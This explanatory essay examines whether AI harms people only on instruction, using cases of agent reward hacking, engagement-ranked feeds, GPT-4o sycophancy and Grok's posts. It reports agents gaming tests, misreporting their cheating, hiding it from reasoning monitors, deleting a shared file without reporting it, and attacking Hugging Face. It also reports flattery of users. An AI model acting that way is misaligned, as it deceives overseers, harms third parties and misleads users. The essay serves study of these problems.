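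Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also tried forbidding the exact exploit available in each setting. This reduced gaming in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which rarely gamed to begin with, and almost eliminated it in the sales setting. But someone using a model for real work would seldom know which exploit to forbid.

Instructions clearly influence these models, but users cannot count on the models to follow them. Checking the work afterwards also misses some cheating. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, AI monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on contest problems but only 42–65% on the software tasks. At a 42% detection rate, the shortcut in the two-action example would still earn more reward on average than honest work. Rogero adds that when developers base part of the reward on a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning, models can learn to keep cheating and conceal it in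 that reasoning.

### What models say about it afterwards

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers tests in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated computer system, within stated rules. Every model tried to cheat in some runs. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that, over 475 runs each, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. AISI treats its figures as minimums because its automatic monitor may have missed some attempts.

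When asked whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited, the models did not reliably mention the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some described a forbidden action as allowed, which AISI thinks may have been a genuine misunderstanding. Misunderstanding cannot explain every case, because in some runs the model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

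These answers are weak evidence about why the models cheated, because a model's account of its own conduct is also generated text shaped by training.

### How much models differ

Cheating rates now vary widely between models. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate, 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash has the highest, 62.8%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%.

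Gray Swan ran each variant five times, and the margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 measured 4.1%, for example, but its true figure could be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. The ranking of the best models is uncertain, but the gap between the best and the worst is too large to be due to chance. Faisal notes that Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for its public ones itself.

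Such a wide range suggests that making models more capable does not inevitably lead to gaming. AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating in its own tests, and attributes much of the variation to how developers train their models.

Changing the tasks also helps. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found that simple measures to make test environments harder to exploit reduced cheating by 87.7%, from about 6.5% to 0.8%, and the agents completed as many tasks as before. But some models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions, so a low cheating rate on Gray Swan's ordinary tasks may not carry over to difficult work. Zhong and colleagues, however, found more cheating on impossible versions of easy tasks than of hard ones, perhaps because faking a repair requires a fairly good understanding of the program.

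### How cheating spreads

Learning to game coding tests may affect a model's behaviour much more widely. Rogero summarises a November 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which models that learned to game rewards during training became far more likely to behave badly in other ways, including deceiving people, disrupting monitoring and sabotaging safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested such a model only by chatting with it could easily think the problem was solved.

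The researchers had more success with a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that gaming is acceptable. The model may keep gaming, but the wider misbehaviour becomes less common. According to Rogero, training then rewards the model only for following instructions, even dubious ones. Nobody yet understands well why the method works. Later research found gaps in it, and its developers recommend it as one defence among several.

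In these experiments, the models that had no permission to cheat went on to misbehave more than those that had it. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI does only what it is programmed to do. If AI misbehaved only on instruction, permission to cheat should make a model's behaviour worse or leave it unchanged.

Cheating can also spread between agents without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six leading models. The agents shared a record of their teammates' work. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When given a new problem and an empty record, 70% of those agents cheated again, compared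 with 32% of agents that had never seen a cheat.

Most agents copied cheats labeled "rejected" as well as accepted ones. Copying an accepted cheat could be considered a kind of obedience, because acceptance suggests that the agent's employer allows it, but that doesn't explain why agents copied rejected cheats.

### Whether the machine did exactly what it was told

Lewis and Halpern could reply that all these systems did exactly what people told them to do. The boat example supports this reply, because the designers' only instruction was a reward for points, and the boat collected points. The designers should have rewarded finishing the race if they wanted the boat to finish it.

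A language model, however, gets a score from its developer during training and later gets requests in words, often from someone else. The claim that AI does only what it is programmed to do is true of the score but not of the request. In METR's runs, the model cheated after being told not to.

A defender of the claim that AI does only what it is programmed to do might answer that the score is the real instruction and the words are only a suggestion. Some evidence supports this. Rogero describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 on assumptions about what people wanted and what the grading program would reward. When the two conflicted, o3 strongly favoured what the grading program would reward, and did so more as training went on.

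This answer makes the programmed-behaviour view much less reassuring. A user who types a request has no say over the score, which the developer chose months earlier. The developer wanted repaired programs, not programs that merely pass tests. Neither the user nor the developer wanted harm, so neither gave a harmful instruction.

The defender has a stronger case where the request was unclear. The loosest ImpossibleBench prompt contained instructions to follow the description and to pass all the tests, but no solution could do both. In one of the multiple-choice settings, the model learns that the grader will give the most points for a particular wrong answer, and it could reasonably take that as a hint about what the user wants. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues acknowledge that their settings may contain ambiguities they missed.

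NIST, the US standards institute, avoids the problem by judging cheating in evaluations by the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model broke an explicit rule or should have known better. That standard makes sense for deciding whether a test measured what it should, but it is too broad for deciding whether a machine disobeyed, because a model can go against the evaluator's intent without breaking any of its instructions. The best evidence against the defender therefore comes from runs with explicit instructions, such as METR's, AISI's and those with the strict ImpossibleBench prompt.

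### From unwanted behaviour to harm

Nearly all these results come from tests. They show unwanted behaviour, such as GPT-5 passing an impossible test or a simulated sales agent logging an invalid sale, but no harm. The wider misbehaviour in MacDiarmid's study is more worrying, but it too is evidence of what such models might do if people relied on them.

Some tests show what the harm would look like. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, which Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished the task without reporting the deletion. A real team might have lost days of work. AISI had a near miss with real systems when it accidentally gave a model an impossible task. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own infrastructure and set off a security alert, but it did no damage.

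Evidence from real use is plentiful but uneven in quality. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts. An AI classifier judged that 1,468 of them did no real damage and that 121 caused irreversible or critical harm. The reports are unverified, and only 217 concern reward hacking, so they don't show how often reward hacking caused severe harm. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. Twenty-five involved both exceeding the task's limits and some form of deception.

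The clearest harm to an outsider happened in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The attack grew out of efforts to fool the automatic scorer of a cybersecurity test. A break-in harms a company even if the intruders destroy nothing, because the company has to find out what they reached and secure it again.

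OpenAI had set these agents a hacking task as a test, and they attacked Hugging Face, a company outside the test, while trying to get a better score. A defender of the causal reading could say that they were attacking on instruction, since the task was to hack. OpenAI may well have been careless in running such a test, but nothing in METR's account suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted Hugging Face attacked.

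## Harms from recommender systems built to raise engagement

Researchers have mostly caught AI agents cheating during tests, whereas recommender systems have been in public use for years. These systems pick which posts and videos each person sees, and Facebook's alone has served nearly three billion users. Companies usually build them to raise engagement, measured by actions such as clicks, replies, shares and watch time. They use this proxy because they cannot count how many people were glad to have read something.

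### How a feed ranks posts

A social media site has far more posts than anyone can read. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* gives a figure of about 400 million new posts a day for Twitter (now X), of which a user reads a few hundred. A typical system narrows them down in six steps:

1. It discards posts that are clearly illegal.
2. It gathers candidates, such as recent posts from accounts the user follows and some from accounts the user does not.
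3. For each candidate, a trained model predicts how likely this user is to take each of several actions, such as liking the post or replying to it.
4. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, which reflects how much the company values that action, and adds up the results.
5. It sorts the candidates by score and shows the highest first, with advertisements in between.
6. It records what the user does, and the company retrains the model on those records.

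According to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Twitter's system in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of action, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. The fourth step is a short formula:

score = sum, over all actions, of weight × predicted probability

People choose these weights, unlike those inside a trained model.

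Suppose a company's recommender system gives a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 15, because its managers want people to talk to each other. A woman who cycles to work opens the app, and the system has two posts to choose from for the top of her feed. One is her cousin's photo of a finished kitchen, and the model predicts a 10% chance that she will like it and a 1% chance that she will reply. The other is a stranger's demand to ban bicycles from main roads, for which the model predicts a 5% chance of each.

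kitchen = 1 × 0.10 + 15 × 0.01 = 0.25

bicycle ban = 1 × 0.05 + 15 × 0.05 = 0.80

The post about the bicycle ban ranks first. The code doesn't mention anger, and the manager who chose the reply weight of 15 may have had in mind old friends catching up. If a reply counted the same as a like, the kitchen post would score higher, 0.11 to 0.10, but any reply weight above 1.25 puts the bicycle ban first.

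She replies that the stranger is an idiot, and the system records that she replied. After a few weeks of similar arguments, the retrained model estimates an 8% chance that she will reply to such posts, so the next one scores 1.25, five times the score of the kitchen post. Meanwhile, the stranger has noticed which of his posts get a response and is writing more like them.

The authorship reading is closer to the truth here than for the X-ray detector that recognised hospitals. People wrote the formula, including the 15, and an engineer could explain from the two scores why the post about the bicycle ban ranked higher. But a trained model produced the predicted probabilities, and nobody wrote a rule to show cyclists posts that infuriate them.

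### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018 Facebook changed the ranking of its News Feed, where users spent most of their time on the site. Mosseri (2018) wrote in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* that the aim was more connection between people and less solitary consumption of media. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research that passive viewing was worse for well-being than interacting with others, and he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. At the end of that month Fortune (2018) reported that the changes had reduced that time by roughly 5%.

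The company also had a commercial motive, according to internal documents that Hagey and Horwitz reviewed for *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (*The Wall Street Journal*, 2021). Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site. The new ranking was meant to reverse the decline by promoting what Facebook called meaningful social interactions. It gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment, with multipliers that depended on whether the people were friends, strangers or members of the same group. At 30 points a reply, before multipliers, the bicycle ban would score 1.55 and the kitchen 0.40.

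Facebook gave emoji reactions, including the angry face, five times as much weight as likes because it took them as a sign that a post had made a stronger emotional impression (Nieman Lab, 2021). The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* reports that a staff member warned this could give feeds a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content".

Facebook staff put together the first version of the weighted measure in just over a month, according to an internal note from December 2017 cited by CNN Business. A Facebook spokeswoman replied that the measure was based on a good deal of research and that the company had tested several versions before launch.

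By the summer of 2018, Facebook's data scientists were finding in surveys that many users thought their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the kind of content that was spreading. A BuzzFeed list of things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race, while its articles on animals and self-care did poorly. Peretti said staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

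Peretti had a business reason to complain, since BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of the year, but Facebook's own researchers came to much the same conclusion. They noted in memos that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, which the new ranking favoured. In April 2019 two of them reported that a Polish party's social media team had gone from about half negative posts to 80% negative because of the change in the algorithm. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and parties in Taiwan and India made similar complaints.

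Politicians may blame an algorithm for their own rudeness because it is convenient. A Facebook spokesman also pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the site existed, but this does not answer the narrower complaint that the ranking rewarded hostile posts. The best evidence in Hagey and Horwitz's account comes from Facebook's own tests. One part of the new formula raised a post's score if people further down a chain of reshares were likely to share or comment on it. When staff reduced that boost for civic and health posts, less false content spread.

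Facebook later added anger to its code as something to correct for. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, describes internal documents that include the announcement of a measure called "p(anger)", apparently a predicted probability of anger, which staff used to make angry reactions count for less.

### What engagement ranking puts in a feed

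Ranked feeds have advantages. According to Cameron and colleagues, a Facebook employee wrote in May 2018 that usage drops immediately when the company turns ranking off, and that the evidence in favour of ranking was nearly universal. But ranking by engagement is meant to increase usage, so the drop does not show whether people value what they see.

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users. Through a browser extension, they collected the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed and the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. The participants then rated all of these tweets in random order. Comparing the two sets helps separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of people's decisions to follow angry accounts.

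The table gives the average difference between the ranked feed and the newest-first feed in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| What participants rated | Difference in the ranked feed |
| --- | --- |
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Reader's own anger after political tweets | +0.37 |
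| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see tweets like these | +0.06 |
| Wish to see political tweets like these | −0.18 |

In the ranked feed, 62% of the political tweets expressed anger, compared with 52% in the newest-first feed. Twitter's own tests had found that ranking made people spend more time on the site, so the proxy went up. People also liked the ranked feed very slightly more overall, but they said they wanted its political tweets less than the ones they would have seen without it.

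Asking users what they want has drawbacks too. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted each person's tweets by whether the person wanted to see more like them, anger and hostility fell. Most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person, and a company could choose from many more.

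*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compares the values of 715 American X users with those expressed in their feeds in September and October 2024. The researchers asked each user how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others, and used a language model to label the values that posts expressed. They then calculated rank correlations, which run from 1, when two lists are in the same order, to −1, when one is the reverse of the other.

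Posts available from accounts that users followed matched the users' values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that X's ranking promoted correlated at −0.15 with users' own. The mismatch was larger for Democrats, at −0.23, than for Republicans, at −0.04, and in a repeat of the study the Republicans' figure was slightly positive.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the cause. People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but their replies fitted much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. Replies were only 6.8% of recorded engagement, but X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Someone who argues with posts they dislike would therefore see more of them, as the cyclist did.

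The researchers say nobody has yet tested this explanation with an experiment. It also rests on little data: only 961 usable actions from 149 people, of which about 65 (6.8%) were replies. Stanford's summary, *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, goes too far when it says users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, since the likes and reposts suggest the opposite.

The explanation has support from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes him as saying that the reply predictor had contributed most to people seeing ragebait (posts written to provoke anger). According to Bier, X had recently multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for friends' posts, which cut ragebait about tenfold. He gave no data and wanted to show that the problem was over, but he had no obvious reason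 to invent its cause.

### Whether the feed changes what people think

A feed with angrier posts may do little harm. If people scroll past the bicycle ban and forget it, they lose a little time and are briefly annoyed. Several experiments have therefore tested whether the feed changes people's political attitudes.

In the best-known experiments on feed ranking, academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones during the 2020 American election. Guess and colleagues reported in 2023 that they found no significant effect on affective polarization, which is how much people dislike the other party compared with their own. This result is evidence against blaming feed ranking for the state of American politics. The change did alter the political content people saw, and they used the sites less.

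Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, offer a partial explanation. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned X users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished the study. Taking people off the ranked feed had no detectable effect on their political attitudes, just as in the Meta study. But among the roughly 1,200 people who had used the chronological feed before, those assigned to the ranked one moved towards conservative positions, by 0.12 standard deviations on an overall index. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

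The two results are consistent if a ranked feed continues to influence people after they stop using it. Gauthier and colleagues found that the ranking promoted conservative posts and led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after turning the ranking off. A study that only switches ranking off would miss this effect, because most of its participants have been using a ranked feed for years.

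Even so, the effects were small, and the ranking did not significantly change affective polarization, party loyalty or well-being. Becoming more conservative is also not a harm. The study shows that a feed can influence people, which any claim of harm requires, but not that this feed harmed them.

Gauthier and colleagues describe another recent experiment on X that did affect polarization. Researchers used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down the feed. The result makes a link between hostile posts and hostile feelings more plausible. But the extension changed the feed in a way that X had not, so the experiment does not measure the effect of X's own ranking.

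These experiments also can't show how ranking changes what people post, because they change the feed for a few thousand people while everyone else goes on posting as before. If a Polish party writes nastier posts because of the ranking, people with chronological feeds read those posts too, so comparing the two groups does not reveal this effect. Milli and colleagues make this point about the Meta study. The political harm could therefore be larger than the experiments suggest, but nobody has measured it.

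Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. If a feed badly hurts one user in 10,000 and doesn't affect the rest, an experiment with 5,000 participants will probably find no effect.

### The death of Molly Russell

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died by suicide in November 2017. In September 2022, the coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that she had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content. An inquest establishes how someone died and does not determine legal liability.

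Walker's *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* describes a girl who was flourishing at school and became depressed, as many people of that age do. Her depression then worsened into an illness. Several online platforms gave her access to material about self-harm and suicide. Some of it romanticised self-harm, and some discouraged her from talking to people who might have helped.

Walker found that the platforms' algorithms sometimes led to binges of pictures, videos and writing, some of which the platforms chose and supplied without Molly asking for it. He wrote that these binges probably had a negative effect on her, and that the material she viewed had likely contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way".

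Walker does not say how much of the material the algorithms supplied and how much Molly found for herself, and he names depression as a cause alongside it. According to The Star's *Bereaved UK father criticises social media firms' response to tragedy* (2023), the inquest heard that Molly saved, shared or liked 16,300 Instagram posts in her last six months. Of these, 2,100, or more than eleven a day, concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. The figure counts the posts she responded to, not the ones Instagram recommended, but a ranking system uses such responses to choose what to show next.

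Meta's reply to the coroner, *Inquest touching upon the death of Molly Russell* (2022), explains that Instagram's ranking is meant to show people the content "they are likely to find the most interesting". That usually helps a cook or a football fan, but a depressed teenager may look longest at the posts that make her worse, and a formula that adds up predicted actions does not account for why she looks. Young people interviewed for *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health* said that when they engaged with something out of concern, or to support somebody, they got more of it. They could not see inside the systems, but the formula would produce what they describe.

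Nothing in Walker's report suggests that anyone at Instagram or Pinterest wanted Molly to come to harm, or told a system to send her such material. The people who made the posts did not choose Molly as a reader, though a defender of the causal reading might point out that a few of them may have wanted to hurt their readers. To the extent that the algorithms brought her the material without her requesting it, they were following an instruction to find what would interest her.

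The case therefore counts against the claim that AI harms people only when someone instructs it to. The evidence is weaker than an experiment would provide, because nobody can find out what would have happened if Molly had had a chronological feed in her last six months. Walker had to judge what was likely from the evidence he heard.

The companies' replies show that they could change their recommendations once they had a reason to. Pinterest promised in its *Regulation 28 Report concerning Molly Russell* (2022) to develop ways of showing teenagers less depressive content, for example by leaving out the "more like this" prompt when a teenager views a depressive post. Meta had begun nudging teenagers to switch topics if they dwelt on one kind of content in Instagram's Explore section, and it had put new users under 16 on a setting that recommends less sensitive material. Molly's father, Ian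 Russell, called the companies' response "underwhelming and unsurprising".

### Harm that continues after someone notices it

A company's position changes as it learns more. It may launch a system without foreseeing the harm, then discover it and leave the system running. The farmer who never thought of her neighbour's bees is like the company at launch. If she finds dead bees by the fence and sprays again the next week in the same wind, she is like the company that knows of the harm and leaves its system running, although the machine's settings have not changed.

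The launch of Facebook's 2018 change belongs mostly to the first stage. James Barnes, a former employee, told Hagey and Horwitz that the company had hoped to bring people closer together and did not understand how the change might backfire. But at least one staff member had warned about controversial posts, so it is more accurate to say that the harm was foreseeable and the people in charge did not take it seriously enough. Walker made a similar point about society in general, saying in remarks reproduced by the Molly Rose Foundation that people had brought the internet's risks into their homes "without appreciating the extent of that risk".

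Facebook took a year or more to discover the harm. The user surveys of 2018 were a warning, and Peretti's email was a complaint from an interested party, but the researchers' report of April 2019 was hard to dismiss. A company needs time to check whether a suspected harm is real and to test a remedy, and it would be unfair to blame Facebook for spending a few months on that.

The third stage is easiest to date from April 2020, when Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, presented Zuckerberg with several fixes. One was to extend the change that had already reduced false content among civic and health posts. Stepanov told colleagues afterwards that Zuckerberg was open to testing it, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI stood for meaningful social interactions, the engagement measure.

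By then Facebook's managers knew about the problem and had a remedy that worked in early tests, but Zuckerberg set a condition that put engagement first. Someone in that position can no longer say that the harm came as a surprise. They are accepting harm to other people to get something they want. An internal Facebook plan for a ranking experiment in countries at risk of unrest included the same trade-off, because staff were to judge the change by its effect on "core growth metrics" as well as on misinformation and inflammatory posts.

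Still, nobody had ordered the harm. A person who orders a result is disappointed if it doesn't happen, but Zuckerberg would presumably have been delighted if the anger and falsehoods had vanished and engagement had stayed the same. His condition implies this, because he was willing to consider a fix that reduced engagement only slightly. The company also did part of what its staff asked. It kept the change for civic and health posts and for a few countries such as Ethiopia and Myanmar. In August 2021 it announced wider tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

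A defender of the causal reading may answer that knowingly leaving a harmful system on amounts to instructing it to do harm. The two can be about equally bad morally, but this answer supports the claim only for harm done after somebody knew. The formula also did damage before then, and the machine's instructions stayed the same when the managers found out.

It is harder to say when the third stage began for Instagram and Pinterest. STV News' *Schoolgirl Molly Russell died from 'negative effects of online content'* reports that a Pinterest executive told the inquest the site was "not safe" when Molly used it, while a Meta executive said she believed that posts the family objected to had been safe. The Pinterest executive was speaking in 2022 about 2017, and the article does not say what either company knew at the time. Whether they should have known is a matter of negligence law, which was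 also the basis for a 2026 verdict against Meta and YouTube. But both companies have had a written warning from a coroner since October 2022.

A company also behaves worse in the third stage if it could have prevented the harm without giving up much. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment by Piccardi and colleagues in which moving hostile political posts down Twitter's feed did not reduce how much people liked and shared posts. If that holds more widely, companies could have prevented some of these harms with little loss of engagement.

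## Chatbot incidents and what caused them

Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. People enjoy hearing that they are right, so this training can produce sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes a description of sycophantic models as "tailoring responses to exploit quirks in the human evaluators" without improving the responses.

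### How ratings become a reward

Suppose a man shows a chatbot his monthly budget and says he can afford a van, but he has forgotten the insurance. The chatbot could congratulate him or point out the omission.

To turn opinions about such replies into a reward, developers usually show raters two replies to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then train a second model, called a reward model, to give each reply a score that predicts the raters' choices. The standard formula is:

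probability that raters prefer A to B = 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If raters prefer the congratulation 60% of the time, perhaps because they didn't notice the missing insurance either, its score will be higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

Developers then use the scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. They usually add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with, since otherwise the chatbot would end up giving the higher-scoring reply every time. The balance between reward and penalty is then best when:

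odds of congratulating after training = odds before × e^(score difference ÷ penalty strength)

The raters favored congratulating the man by 60 to 40. If the chatbot was equally likely to give either reply at first and the penalty strength is 0.1, the odds that it congratulates him rise to about 58 to 1, or 98% of the time. With a penalty strength of 1, it would congratulate him 60% of the time, matching the raters, but it would also learn less from them about everything else.

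Ratings from ordinary users can make this worse because users may rate an answer before they see its consequences. The man with the budget, for example, gives a thumbs-up before his insurance bill arrives.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

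The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of feedback and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Here is how a new signal can do that, using invented numbers. Suppose the main signal scores the warning about insurance 0.3 higher than the congratulation, and the thumbs signal scores the congratulation 0.4 higher than the warning. If the main signal makes up 80% of the reward and the thumbs signal 20%, training favors the warning, 0.24 to 0.08. If each makes up half, training favors the congratulation, 0.20 to 0.15, even though nobody has changed their mind about what a good answer is.

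The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, including most of those that tested behaviour. In a trial with a small number of users, those who got the new version seemed to like it, as one would expect of a chatbot that flattered them. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each model before launch, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy, which OpenAI had no pre-launch test for. OpenAI gave the evaluations and the user trial more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the update, a decision it has since called "the wrong call".

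OpenAI also says the safety evaluations that could block a launch were mostly about direct harm by a malicious user. They included questions about suicide and health, but tests designed mainly to catch people who ask for something harmful will tend to miss a model that harms people who made no harmful request, and in that respect OpenAI's tests resembled the programmed-behaviour view.

OpenAI finished the release on a Friday and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

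Nobody at OpenAI had instructed the model to flatter people, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it. Training caused the flattery, and the missing test let it reach users. OpenAI's account is more credible because the company is admitting its own mistake, but OpenAI calls the explanation an early assessment and does not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had more simply blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

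### What sycophancy does to people who want advice

OpenAI's post-mortem does not identify anyone the update hurt. The best evidence that sycophancy affects people comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They first measured how often 11 leading models explicitly endorsed a user's actions. On 3,027 general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the person's actions 39% of the time, and the researchers put the models' average 47% higher. The models also endorsed the actions in 47% of 6,560 statements describing behavior such as deception, irresponsibility or harm to oneself or others.

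The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where the forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong. The models took the writer's side in 51% of them. The human figure for comparison is zero only because the researchers chose the posts this way, and some individual voters presumably disagreed with the verdict.

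Two experiments then tested the effect on people. In the first, 804 participants read about a dispute and imagined themselves as the person in the wrong. Half read an AI response that supported that person, and half read one that did not. In the second, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers made one version of the chatbot about as sycophantic as commercial models and another version non-sycophantic. Participants answered on scales from 1 to 7.

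| Difference made by the sycophantic version | Imagined dispute | Participant's own conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 points (62%) | +1.04 points (25%) |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair things | −1.45 points (28%) | −0.49 points (10%) |
| Rated quality of the responses | 9% higher | 9% higher |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, which is the more realistic test. They appeared whether the AI wrote like a person or a machine, and they changed little when the researchers accounted for personality and attitudes to AI. The sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, which may partly explain the effects.

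The study is limited as evidence of harm because it measured what people said they would do, and the researchers chose low-stakes conflicts. Both groups also used an AI, so the results don't show whether the sycophantic chatbot made people more stubborn than they had been or the other chatbot made them more conciliatory. A version published in *Science* in March 2026 expanded the study to more than 2,400 participants and reached the same conclusions.

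The last row of the table is the most relevant to what caused these incidents. Participants trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again, although it gave them worse advice. Training a chatbot on such ratings will make it more sycophantic, even if the developer doesn't want that. Cheng and colleagues add that a developer who notices the problem has little commercial reason to stop.

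### Grok's antisemitic posts

Written instructions can also produce unwanted behaviour. On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and temporarily stopped the bot from replying in text.

Four days later xAI apologised and blamed a change to the bot's instructions that had been live for 16 hours, not the underlying model. The added text told Grok to be unafraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to keep its reply engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to echo the extremist views in users' posts instead of refusing to answer. xAI said it had identified the lines by experimenting with the instructions, which is a better method than OpenAI's reasoning about its update, but it did not publish the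 results.

This case supports the claim that AI does only what it is programmed to do more than the other cases do. A person wrote the instructions that triggered Grok's replies, and some users deliberately gave it harmful instructions, trying to make it say vile things. But xAI said it had not intended the result, and its instructions do not mention Jews or Hitler. The hatred came from users' posts and Grok's training data, and no safeguard caught the replies before they were posted.

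xAI has less of an excuse than OpenAI. Whoever tells a bot to give offence and to imitate the tone of X can expect some ugly posts, even if not these particular ones. In that respect xAI was closer to the farmer who knows which way the wind is blowing than to the one who has never thought about the bees.

### Garcia and Raine

The most serious claims against chatbots concern deaths, and most of what the public knows about those deaths comes from lawsuits. An allegation is a claim that one side has not yet proved. An admission is a fact that a party concedes against its own interest, such as OpenAI's account of the April update. A finding is what a judge or jury decides after hearing evidence. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case early on assumes for the sake of argument that the allegations are true, so a refusal to dismiss is not a finding that they are.

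Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, whose service, Character.AI, lets people talk to invented characters. Garcia alleged that her son had become deeply attached to one of these characters, and that in their last exchange it urged him to come home to it. She also sued the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025). Her claims included product liability, negligence and wrongful death.

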